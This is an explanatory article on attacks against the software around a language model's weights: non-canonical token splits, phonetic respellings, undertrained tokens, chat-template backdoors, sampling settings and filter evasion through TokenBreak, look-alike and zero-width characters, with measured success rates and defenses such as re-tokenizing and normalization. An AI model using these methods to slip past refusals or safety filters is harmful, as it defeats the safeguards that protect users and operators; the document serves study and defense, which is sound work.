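# Attacks on the machinery around a language model's weights: tokenizers, chat templates, sampling, output probabilities and stopping

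## What lies between a language model's weights and the user?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and each has a number. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers used to calculate, from a list of token numbers, a score for every token that might come next. Ordinary software arranges the messages of a conversation into one sequence, splits the text into tokens, picks each next token from the scores, determines when the answer is over and turns the token numbers back into text. This software and its settings make up the serving system.

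Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence. Jailbreaks, the best-known ways around a refusal, work through the wording of a request. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the steps around the weights. Some make a refusal less likely. Others let a stranger's text pass for part of the conversation's structure, expose details of a hidden model, or keep a model generating long after it should have stopped. For this reason, Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a "large language model system" broadly to include prompts, safety policies, tools, monitoring and human operators as well as the weights.

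### From question to reply

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" into a chat service. The question first goes through a chat template, a small program that arranges messages into the single sequence a model takes as input. Each message has a role, usually system (standing instructions from whoever built the application), user or assistant (the model's own turns). The template marks these roles with control tokens, which are tokens reserved for showing structure, such as the start of a turn or a tool result. For this question, the template produces a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

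Without that last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts a large public library of models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The same mechanism allows prefill, where someone places text at the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A programmer who wants a reply in a fixed data format can supply its first few characters this way.

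Next comes the tokenizer, the program that turns text into token numbers and back. With invented numbers, the result might be:

1, 512, 88, 40, 3071, 67, 9205, 31, 2, 3

Here 1 opens the user's turn, 2 closes it and 3 opens the assistant's. The seven numbers between 1 and 2 stand for the six words and the question mark. A tokenizer splits any given text in one way, called its canonical tokenization, but other splits are often possible. "Australia" could be one token or two shorter ones, and both would turn back into the same word. The model receives only this list of numbers. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the input as one flat sequence in which a small reserved subset of numbers marks where a system instruction ends and untrusted data begins.

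The model then uses its weights to convert each token number into a fixed list of values, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the model defines a probability for token tᵢ given all the tokens before it, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, rather than storing a finished answer.

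A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With uᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a number set by whoever controls the sampling, it reads:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, but this example uses three, with invented logits: "Canberra" has 2, "The" has 1 and "Sydney" has 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. Temperature 2 halves every logit before the exponential, which brings the probabilities closer together, while temperature 0.5 doubles every logit and spreads the probabilities further apart.

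| First token of the answer | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "The" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how often the sampler picks lower-ranked tokens, but it doesn't change the ranking. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting software simply takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

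Some services also return log-probabilities with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities above, so at temperature 1 "Canberra" has about −0.41 and "The" about −1.41. They differ by exactly 1, as the two logits do.

Most systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "Canberra" reaches only 0.67, and adding "The" brings the total to 0.91, so the system discards "Sydney". It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.91, which gives "Canberra" 0.73 and "The" 0.27.

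*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to improve the quality of generated text. In its tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, greedy decoding fell into repetition in about 74% of passages, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.36% with top-p at 0.95. Sampling from the whole distribution avoided the loops but picked too many unlikely tokens, and the text became incoherent. The fixed k in top-k sampling also fits badly, since sometimes dozens of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one is. This work was unrelated to refusals, but the same controls now sit between the weights and every refusal a model gives.

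The order of these operations also matters, as Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* points out, and it varies between serving engines. vLLM, an open-source engine, applies temperature before top-k and top-p. The server program of llama.cpp, another open-source engine, applies temperature last by default, according to Debian's manual page. With temperature set to 2 and top-p to 0.9, the two engines give different results from the same logits. In vLLM, temperature first changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The first two reach only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three tokens, and the answer starts with "Sydney" almost one time in five. llama.cpp applies top-p while the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first two already exceed 0.9, so top-p removes "Sydney" as a possible first token, and temperature then changes the other two probabilities to about 0.62 and 0.38.

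Default settings differ too. In llama.cpp they are temperature 0.8, top-k 40 and top-p 0.95, plus a rule that removes any token less than a twentieth as likely as the most likely one. vLLM's built-in defaults are temperature 1 and no tokens removed. vLLM also normally computes log-probabilities from the original logits, before temperature and any penalties, so the values it returns may not match the probabilities it sampled from.

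Suppose the system draws "The". It adds that token's number to the end of the sequence and runs the weights again to score the possible next tokens. Repeating these steps produces "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

An answer usually ends when the software draws an end token, a control token that has a logit and can be drawn like any other. The weights can make this token likely, but the software has to stop when it is drawn. The answer also ends if it reaches a length limit or contains a stop sequence, which is a string chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, adds a full context window, which means the conversation has reached the greatest length the model can handle. All of these conditions can be adjusted somewhere. In vLLM, an operator can have the engine ignore the end token, and the default length limit is 16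 tokens, just enough for our sentence about Canberra.

A lookup table turns token numbers back into text. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues note in *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) that this table sits on the computer's main processor, while the weights usually sit on a graphics processor, and that serving software looks up each token as soon as it arrives so that the reply can appear word by word. By default, vLLM leaves control tokens out of the visible text. It rejects a request that sets a stop sequence with text conversion switched off, because it has to find the sequence in the text. It also holds back the last few characters of a reply in case they are the start of a stop sequence.

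Many services add filters, which are separate classifiers that check requests or replies for harmful content. A filter can check a request before the chat template is applied. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes filters as a protective layer that doesn't require changing the model's weights, and gives Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool as examples. On Anthropic's service, a safety classifier can decline a request, and the service then reports "refusal" in the field that would otherwise record a natural end or a length limit. When a user's request is refused, the refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model's weights.

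### Who can reach which step

Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker, including people who poison training data. Four attacker positions are enough to cover the steps from request to reply.

| Step | Supplies only text | Sets a service's options | Distributes a model file | Runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Only the text inside a message | Messages and roles; prefill where offered | Yes | Yes |
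| Tokenizer | Only its input | Only its input | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logits and log-probabilities | No | Can read some where offered | Only by altering the weights | Can read and change all |
| Sampling settings | No | Where offered | Default values | Yes |
| Stop conditions | No | Stop sequences, length limit | End token, default values | Yes |
| Conversion back to text | No | Rarely | Through the tokenizer | Yes |
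| Filters | Only their input | Rarely | No | Can leave them out |

An attacker who can only supply text may be the user or the author of a web page or email that the system later fetches and pastes into a conversation. Yang and colleagues define this attacker as someone who chooses the characters of a message or document but never the token numbers. This position is by far the most common, and although it seems weak, the tokenizer and the filters both have to process whatever the attacker writes.

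A developer who builds on a hosted model, which is reachable only through its provider's service, sends requests with options attached. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* documents temperature and top-p among these options and warns that the available options differ from model to model. The provider therefore decides how much the developer can control, and can add or withdraw options.

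The person who distributes a model file acts earlier and may no longer be involved when the attack takes effect. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, usually comes with its tokenizer and chat template, and by default llama.cpp takes the template from the file's own metadata. Whoever prepares or repackages the file can therefore alter these parts without changing the weights. The user's message can be entirely innocent in a template attack, because such attacks "originate at the template layer itself". *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the source of that description, proposes controlling who writes templates and where they come from, because restricting what templates can do would break legitimate uses.

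Someone who runs the weights on their own machine controls everything in the table. They can also retrain the model, so an attack through the sampling settings may only save them effort. The same attack matters more if a developer on a hosted service can carry it out, and more still if it requires only text. Published attack success rates (the share of test requests on which an attack succeeded) are hard to interpret without knowing what access the study assumed the attacker had. This access also matters when developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

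### Why safety training depends on the other steps

*RSafe* (2025) sorts safety work on language models into three stages: filtering the data for the first, general round of training; training the model further on examples of good answers or on human judgments of which answer is better; and putting classifiers around the finished product. Training models to refuse belongs mostly to the middle stage and changes only the weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) treats aligning a model as building safety behaviors into its parameters, or weights.

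The examples used to train a model to refuse reached the weights as token sequences that one tokenizer had split and one template had arranged, with the assistant's turn always opening the same way. Training raises the score of a refusal after sequences like those. How the model responds to sequences in another form depends on how well the training generalizes, which nothing in the procedure guarantees. Hugging Face gives a mild example in which two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different control tokens. Such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Later training also adds refusal, and there is no obvious reason why the wrong tokens couldn't weaken that too.

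There is more direct evidence that refusals depend on the template. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined the fixed tokens that the template inserts between the user's request and the start of the answer. It found that a range of safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at those tokens when making safety-related decisions, and it traced part of their vulnerability to jailbreaks to this reliance. Reducing the reliance looked promising as a fix. Similarly, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple linear rule can tell harmful from harmless content using the model's internal state at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. This held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, and inserting the same tokens again further into an answer made the signal stronger.

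One paper treats this as a weak point and the other as a resource for defense, and both can be right. A signal that is easy to read at the header does not prove that refusal fails without the header. Testing that requires changing the template or the opening of the answer and counting how often the model still refuses. Still, developers have little reason to assume that a behavior so closely tied to a few fixed tokens will survive any change to them.

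The later steps matter because training can raise the logit of a token that begins a refusal, but the sampling settings then determine how often the system draws that token, as they did with "Sydney". A measured refusal rate therefore applies only to the template and settings used in the test. Developers can help others reproduce that combination. OpenAI, for example, recommends its own library for models that use its "harmony" message format, such as the open-weight gpt-oss models, so that everyone's software builds the same token sequences. People who run the weights themselves can ignore this advice.

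## Why does splitting the same text differently weaken a model's refusals?

A refusal test fixes how the tokenizer splits each request, as well as the template and the sampling settings. Developers train refusals on canonical splits and usually test on them too. In several open-weight models, splitting the same text differently is enough to make harmful answers more likely.

### How one word can have many splits

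Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build a vocabulary, this algorithm starts with single characters (or the bytes that encode them), finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the order it learned them, so it always splits a given text the same way. But the shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, and a program that sends tokens directly to the model can use them instead of the longer ones.

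*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the word "penguin" as an example. The tokenizer of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, splits it into "p" and "enguin". But the vocabulary also contains "peng", "uin" and each single letter, so the same word can be split into "peng" and "uin" or into seven letters.

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so the word has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. For "penguin" that is 2⁶, or 64. The real number is lower because the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces. It still grows exponentially with the length of the text, because any split of one word can be combined with any split of the next. If every word in a ten-word sentence had four splits, the sentence would have 4¹⁰ splits, more than a million. One short example in slides by Geh and colleagues has 784 splits under the vocabulary of Llama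 2, an older model.

They measure how unusual a split is by counting the tokens that must be inserted into the canonical split to produce it, ignoring deletions. "peng" + "uin" is at distance 2. Splitting the word into its seven letters gives a distance of 6, because the canonical split already contains "p".

### Effects on accuracy and on refusals

Geh and colleagues first tested whether models can still understand text split in unusual ways. They wrote 15 questions with four possible answers each and tried them on three open-weight models: Llama 3 (1 billion weights), Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 (7 billion). At each distance from the canonical split, they drew 128 random splits of a question and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy declined smoothly with distance, so splits close to the canonical one lowered it only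 slightly.

Fifteen questions is a small test, but *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 20 English benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Splitting everything into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

Unusual splits may do less harm in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits reduced Llama 3.1 8B's performance by an average of 23.8%, about twice the loss in English, though the benchmarks differ. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Results were worse for languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. On one benchmark, most of the loss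 remained even when the unusual split had nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input can't be the whole explanation.

Harmful compliance, by contrast, tended to be lowest with the canonical split. Geh and colleagues took a single harmful request, drew 16 random splits at each distance from the canonical one and generated 32 answers to each split. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to an answer that does what the request asked. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell, possibly because very unusual splits had started to damage its understanding of the request. OLMo 2's score seemed to keep rising.

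A larger experiment used three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, Malicious and Masterkey. Geh and colleagues used the model's output scores to help choose a split for each request, instead of splitting at random. Each cell below gives the average StrongREJECT score with the canonical split and then with the chosen one.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
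| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

Every score rose, though by very different amounts. These are average scores rather than attack success rates, so 0.28 doesn't mean that 28% of the requests succeeded. A new split wasn't always the strongest attack. On Gemma 2 with AdvBench, an older method called AutoDAN, which adds text around the request, scored higher, at 0.43. The two methods also worked together. On OLMo 2 with AdvBench, AutoDAN scored 0.24 alone and 0.67 with the new splits. The same splits also increased the number of harmful requests that got past two safety filters.

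### Why refusals might fail before understanding does

A model can understand an unusually split request well enough to answer it and still not refuse it. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between two stages of training. Pretraining, the first and more general stage, covers an enormous amount of text, and they think what a model learns there about a word carries over to many possible splits of it. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data. It makes harmful answers less likely, but mainly when the request is split in the canonical way. An unusual split can therefore be close enough to the pretraining data for the model to understand it but too far from the safety data to trigger a refusal. They conclude that a full fix might require building safety into pretraining.

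Zheng and colleagues found evidence for the first half of this account. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat words split in unusual ways. The base model, which had only been pretrained, got 90.8% right, and the version with later training got 92.0%. Pretraining alone was evidently enough for the model to recognize the words.

Their other results make the second half of the explanation harder to accept as it stands. Given a request split into single characters, base models produced garbled text full of invented spellings. Models began to answer fluently with instruction tuning, a later stage that trains them on requests paired with good answers. Instruction tuning is also small compared with pretraining and uses canonical splits, yet its effect carried over to splits the model hadn't been trained on. If fluent answering can generalize this way, the small scale of safety training can't by itself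 explain why refusal doesn't. Perhaps refusal depends on more specific features of the request. Instruction tuning also needed a template that separates the request from the answer. Without one, a measure of correct spelling in the answers fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

Another possible explanation is that refusals are weaker on messy text of any kind, and that models process an unusual split much like a misspelling. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 pairs of words, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split unusually, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%, so neither could reliably tell the two apart.

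A developer could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on increasing numbers of refusal examples, all with canonical splits. If Geh and colleagues are right about scale, refusals on unusual splits should gradually recover. The test would need hundreds of harmful requests with random splits, since the existing curve comes from one request and the splits in the table were chosen for their effect. It would also need real misspellings for comparison. Harmless requests in the same unusual splits would check that the model hadn't just learned to refuse anything that looks strange.

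### Who can choose the split

To use any of these splits, an attacker has to give the model token numbers directly. Someone who can send only text can't do that, because the service runs its own tokenizer on the text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models against attacks, notes that hosted models typically accept only text and don't let users control tokenization. Geh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their method of choosing splits needs the model's output scores, which many providers restrict.

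That leaves people who run the weights themselves and services that accept token numbers. People who run the weights gain little from changing the split, because they could retrain the model anyway. A service that accepts token numbers from strangers has a real problem, because its users could change the split without controlling the weights.

The same condition affects how to interpret other published attacks. Many methods work directly on token numbers and assume that an attacker could produce the same sequence by typing. According to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier tools checked this by converting the attack string alone to text and back to tokens. This check missed cases where the tokenizer joins the end of one part of the input to the beginning of the next, for instance where the attack string meets the template, so some of the sequences that passed could never come from typed text.

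### Misspelled words that arrive as ordinary text

An attacker who can only type can also change the tokens by changing the spelling. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025; revised 2026) studies the informal spellings people use in text messages, such as "dezain" for "design". A misspelled word has its own canonical split, usually into several short pieces, and a model can often still interpret it correctly.

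They took 460 harmful requests, recast them as hypothetical scenarios in English, mixed in Hindi written in Latin letters, and finally respelled the sensitive words by sound. Four models answered each version at six temperatures, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. These are the average attack success rates without any further jailbreak text:

| Model | English | Mixed with Hindi | Mixed and respelled |
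|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Respelling roughly doubled the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. For Gemma and Mistral, the increase came entirely from mixing in Hindi, and respelling then lowered the rate slightly. When the models didn't refuse the respelled requests, 99% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 95% of Llama's were relevant, compared with 65% of Gemma's and 74% of Mistral's. Respelling seems to help an attacker most with models that are good enough at languages to understand the respelled requests. All four models are old, but the same method also raised success rates on Nano Banana Pro, a more recent Google image generator.

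Aswal and Jaiswal trace the effect to the tokenizer. They estimated how much each input token contributed to a refusal in Llama 3, and found that sensitive English words contributed strongly but the fragments of their respelled versions did not. This illustrates the idea well but doesn't establish it. They chose their small set of prompts because respelling worked on them, and in one example a Hindi translation had replaced the English word altogether.

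Their other experiment suggests that much of the problem lies deeper in the weights. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless English prompts using Llama 3's internal state at each of its 32 layers, then applied the classifiers to respelled prompts. At the input, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. It rose to about 99% between layers 7 and 17, then fell back to about 50% from layer 24 onward. So the model's internal state in the middle layers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones despite the respelling. The later layers apparently either didn't use that information or represented it in a form the English classifiers couldn't detect.

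Aswal and Jaiswal then retrained only the layers after the 17th, so that respelled prompts would lead to the same internal states and output probabilities as their English versions. They used no new examples of refusals. On 521 automatically respelled requests, the attacks' success rate fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The retraining left almost half of the successful attacks in place, and Aswal and Jaiswal tested it only on the mixture of Hindi and English they had used throughout.

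### Tokens that training hardly touched

A model can mishandle even correctly spelled text in its canonical split. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, before they train the model. A string that is common in the text used to build the tokenizer can be rare in the model's training data, in which case training barely adjusts the embedding of its token. When that token appears in a request, the model may misread it or produce unrelated output.

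*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) automated the search for these undertrained tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) later used the same software to examine three code-writing models. In one, StarCoder2, 44% of the undertrained tokens came from variable names or parts of them, which suggests a few large software projects had too much influence on the vocabulary. Sampling from a wider range of projects when building the tokenizer could prevent many of these tokens.

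The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one of the three tasks on 14.88% of tokens, ranging from 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for the much older Mistral 7B. This definition of failure is broad, since a model can miscount the letters of a token it otherwise handles well. The models failed repetition, the most basic task, on only about 55% of the failing tokens. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of similar behavior in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

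These tokens can affect safety as well as accuracy. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. When they replaced the faulty tokens with other splits of the same strings, the share fell to 6.1%. The wording was identical both times, so the difference must come from the token numbers. Unlike the attack with unusual splits, this one needs no special access, because the service's own tokenizer produces the faulty token from ordinary text.

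### Re-tokenizing and retraining

The simplest repair for unusual splits is re-tokenizing, in which the server turns incoming token numbers back into text and runs its own tokenizer on that text. Geh and colleagues object that this can lose information, because different tokens sometimes turn into the same text. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. This hardly matters for refusals, since the model still receives the canonical split of whatever text comes out. It mainly harms people who have a good reason to send token numbers. Zheng and colleagues, for example, raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping the digits from the right instead of the left.

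Re-tokenizing doesn't help against respelled words or undertrained tokens, because the server's tokenizer would produce the same tokens again. With undertrained tokens, the canonical split causes the problem. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with tokens that contain only part of a character. Certain phrases built from these tokens caused Llama 3.1 to produce false output, and splitting the same phrases differently cut the rate of false output by 90%.

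GlitchPatch, a repair proposed by Tang and colleagues, uses this fact. For each faulty token, it stores a tested replacement made of shorter tokens and substitutes it after the tokenizer has run. This fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens and left all other input unchanged. Deleting the joins that create faulty tokens is a cruder approach, and it did more harm than good because many ordinary tokens depend on the same joins. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 36.8% of the faulty tokens but broke 9.7% of the good ones, which increased the total number of faulty tokens.

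A service can use both repairs if it re-tokenizes first and makes the replacements afterward. The service would then send the model some unusual splits itself, so the developer should repeat the refusal tests with the replacements on. Any change to the weights also requires recomputing the replacements, which took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

The other approach is to train the model on many splits of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a multiple-choice task about letters within words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 94% on canonical splits and 6.1% on splits chosen to mislead it. After fine-tuning on varied splits, it scored 69.6% under the same kind of attack and did no worse on ordinary input, even though its pretraining had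 used only canonical splits. In a separate test on a very small model, varied splits in pretraining gave only mild protection unless fine-tuning used them too. Both results suggest that developers could make the repair in the later stages of training, which would take less compute than the change to pretraining that Geh and colleagues have in mind.

Ghosh and Jyothi gained much less from a similar method. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, each in 30 copies with different splits, and accuracy on random splits across the languages they tested rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on 30 identical copies with the canonical split gave 73.7%, so varying the splits added about one point. However, Qwen3 had less to gain, because before fine-tuning, unusual splits hurt its performance far less than they hurt the small Llama model's on a task about letters.

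Neither study trained or tested refusals. A convincing test would train refusals on varied splits and then attack the retrained model with splits chosen against it. It should also include respelled requests, which anyone can type, unlike unusual splits. If models treat unusual splits as bad spelling, as the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest, training on one might also help with the other.

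## What happens when a safety filter and the model read a text differently?

On many services, a respelled request has to pass a filter before it reaches the model. Most filters are themselves language models, usually much smaller than the one they protect. They often have their own tokenizers, so the filter and the model can receive the same text as different sequences of tokens. If the filter doesn't flag the request but the model can still interpret it, the model may answer it.

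*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on running filters over encrypted text, writes this arrangement in symbols. If x is the user's text, the model receives A(x) and the filter receives B(x), where A and B are separate templates and B also adds instructions for judging the request. Each input then becomes a separate list of token numbers, with its own length and embedding table, and the same word may be split differently in each list.

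The mismatch matters because the large model is usually better than the filter at making sense of damaged text. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) shuffled the letters of nearly every word, or inserted several invisible characters for every visible one, and many large models still performed well. Yeung (2026) writes in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* that filters have often not been trained on such text.

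Length can also cause a mismatch. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that slips unauthorized instructions to a model, for instance through a web page), handles 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. But the model receives the whole prompt, so it can connect passages that the filter scanned separately.

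### TokenBreak

*The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack whose success seems to depend on the filter's tokenizer. The researchers slightly changed the spelling of certain words. Filters that had caught the original text missed the altered version, while the target model responded as before. The researchers automated the test and ran it on many public classifiers for prompt injection, toxic language and spam.

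| Tokenizer | How it splits a word | Model families | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Applies joins in the order it learned them | RoBERTa | Yes |
| WordPiece | Takes the longest known piece, starting from the left | BERT, DistilBERT | Yes |
| Unigram | Picks the most probable split of the whole word | DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | No |

How a tokenizer splits a word determines which tokens a filter can react to. Suppose a filter has learned to react to the token "where", and the vocabulary contains "no", "now", "here" and "where" but not "nowhere". WordPiece takes the longest match from the left, so it splits "nowhere" into "now" and "here", and the token "where" never appears. Byte-pair encoding produces the same split if it learned the joins that make "now" before the one that joins "w" to "h", because the "w" is already taken.

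Unigram compares complete splits of a word by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. With invented probabilities of 0.02 for "no" and 0.01 for "where", that split scores 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. If "now" has 0.005 and "here" has 0.008, their split scores 0.00004. Unigram therefore chooses "no" and "where", and the filter gets the token it reacts to. TokenBreak exploits this difference between tokenizers by changing a word so that the first two kinds of tokenizer split the part the filter depends on.

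Evans and colleagues report which model families were vulnerable but give no success rates. DistilBERT filters were always vulnerable, and the researchers correctly predicted that the attack would fail on every DeBERTa-v2 or v3 model they came across. They also tested three prompts on a filter that uses byte-pair encoding. The filter caught all three originals and missed all three altered versions. This shows that the mismatch happens in practice, but three prompts are too few to show how often.

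The explanation is plausible, but DeBERTa differs from the other families in architecture and pretraining as well as in its tokenizer. A cleaner experiment would train the same classifier with three different tokenizers and attack each version.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

The same mismatch can arise without any visible change to the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as different letters, although they look identical in most fonts. It also includes characters with no width. Swapping in a lookalike letter or inserting a zero-width character changes the tokenizer's input, and the tokenizer may then break a familiar word into fragments.

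Detectors of AI-written text are classifiers much like safety filters, and research on them has measured this fragmentation. In *NormDetect* (2026), documents with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens before cleaning and 327 after, while documents with zero-width characters averaged 506 before and 279 after. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that replacing 5% of characters let 13% of AI-written texts past a RoBERTa detector that had caught all of them. Replacing 20% let 41% through, and replacing more made no difference. The paper attributes this to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones, which the detector learned little about.

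The most detailed figures on safety filters come from Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They disguised 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve ways, including invisible characters, look-alike characters, added accents and upside-down text. The table gives the average share of disguised prompts that each filter labeled harmless.

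| Filter | Underlying model | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | ModernBERT | 88% | 92% |
| Protect AI v1 | DeBERTa-v3 | 77% | 51% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Not public | 72% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | mDeBERTa-v3 | 70% | 73% |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | Random forest on embeddings | Not tested | 73% |
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa-v3 | 20% | Not tested |

Look-alike characters, zero-width characters and accents each had an average success rate between 44% and 76%. Randomly deleting characters worked least often, succeeding for 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks.

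Three of these filters come from the DeBERTa family that resisted TokenBreak, but two of the three failed most of the time. A Unigram tokenizer can't recover a familiar word whose letters have been replaced. The second Protect AI filter let through about a quarter as many injections as the first. Both share the same underlying model, so the improvement most likely came from the later training.

These percentages don't show how often a full attack would work, because Hackett and colleagues counted a success whenever the filter labeled a prompt harmless, whether or not a model would then have acted on it. This matters most for text written entirely in invisible characters. One such method evaded the filters every time, but *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested five models from two providers, found that the models almost never followed invisible instructions without tools or a hint about the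 encoding. With tools, such as the ability to run code, they could decode the instructions. A method that always evades the filters may therefore be little threat to a plain chatbot but a much greater one to an agent. Hackett and colleagues finished notifying the vendors in April 2025, so current versions of these filters may do better.

### Normalizing the text

Normalization converts text to a standard form before anything else processes it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines several forms, including NFC and NFKC. NFC unifies different encodings of the same character, such as "ç" stored as one character or as a "c" followed by a cedilla. NFKC also replaces variants such as full-width letters and superscripts with their plain equivalents, so 2⁹ becomes 29, a serious change in a math question. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied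 to arbitrary text" and recommends NFC for general use.

Neither form converts a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because they are separate letters. Converting it requires a table of look-alikes, and removing zero-width characters requires a separate step. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, combined these steps and tested them on nine detectors of AI-written text, all in English. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters and returned every detector to its normal performance. For look-alikes, a table of 47 pairs restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

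A larger table did more harm than the small one. It contained 1,861 characters that resemble basic Latin letters and symbols, taken from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). Using it changed 15% of the documents that nobody had tampered with, compared with 3% for the small table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. The Consortium presents its mechanisms as ways to detect possible security problems, which is different from rewriting text.

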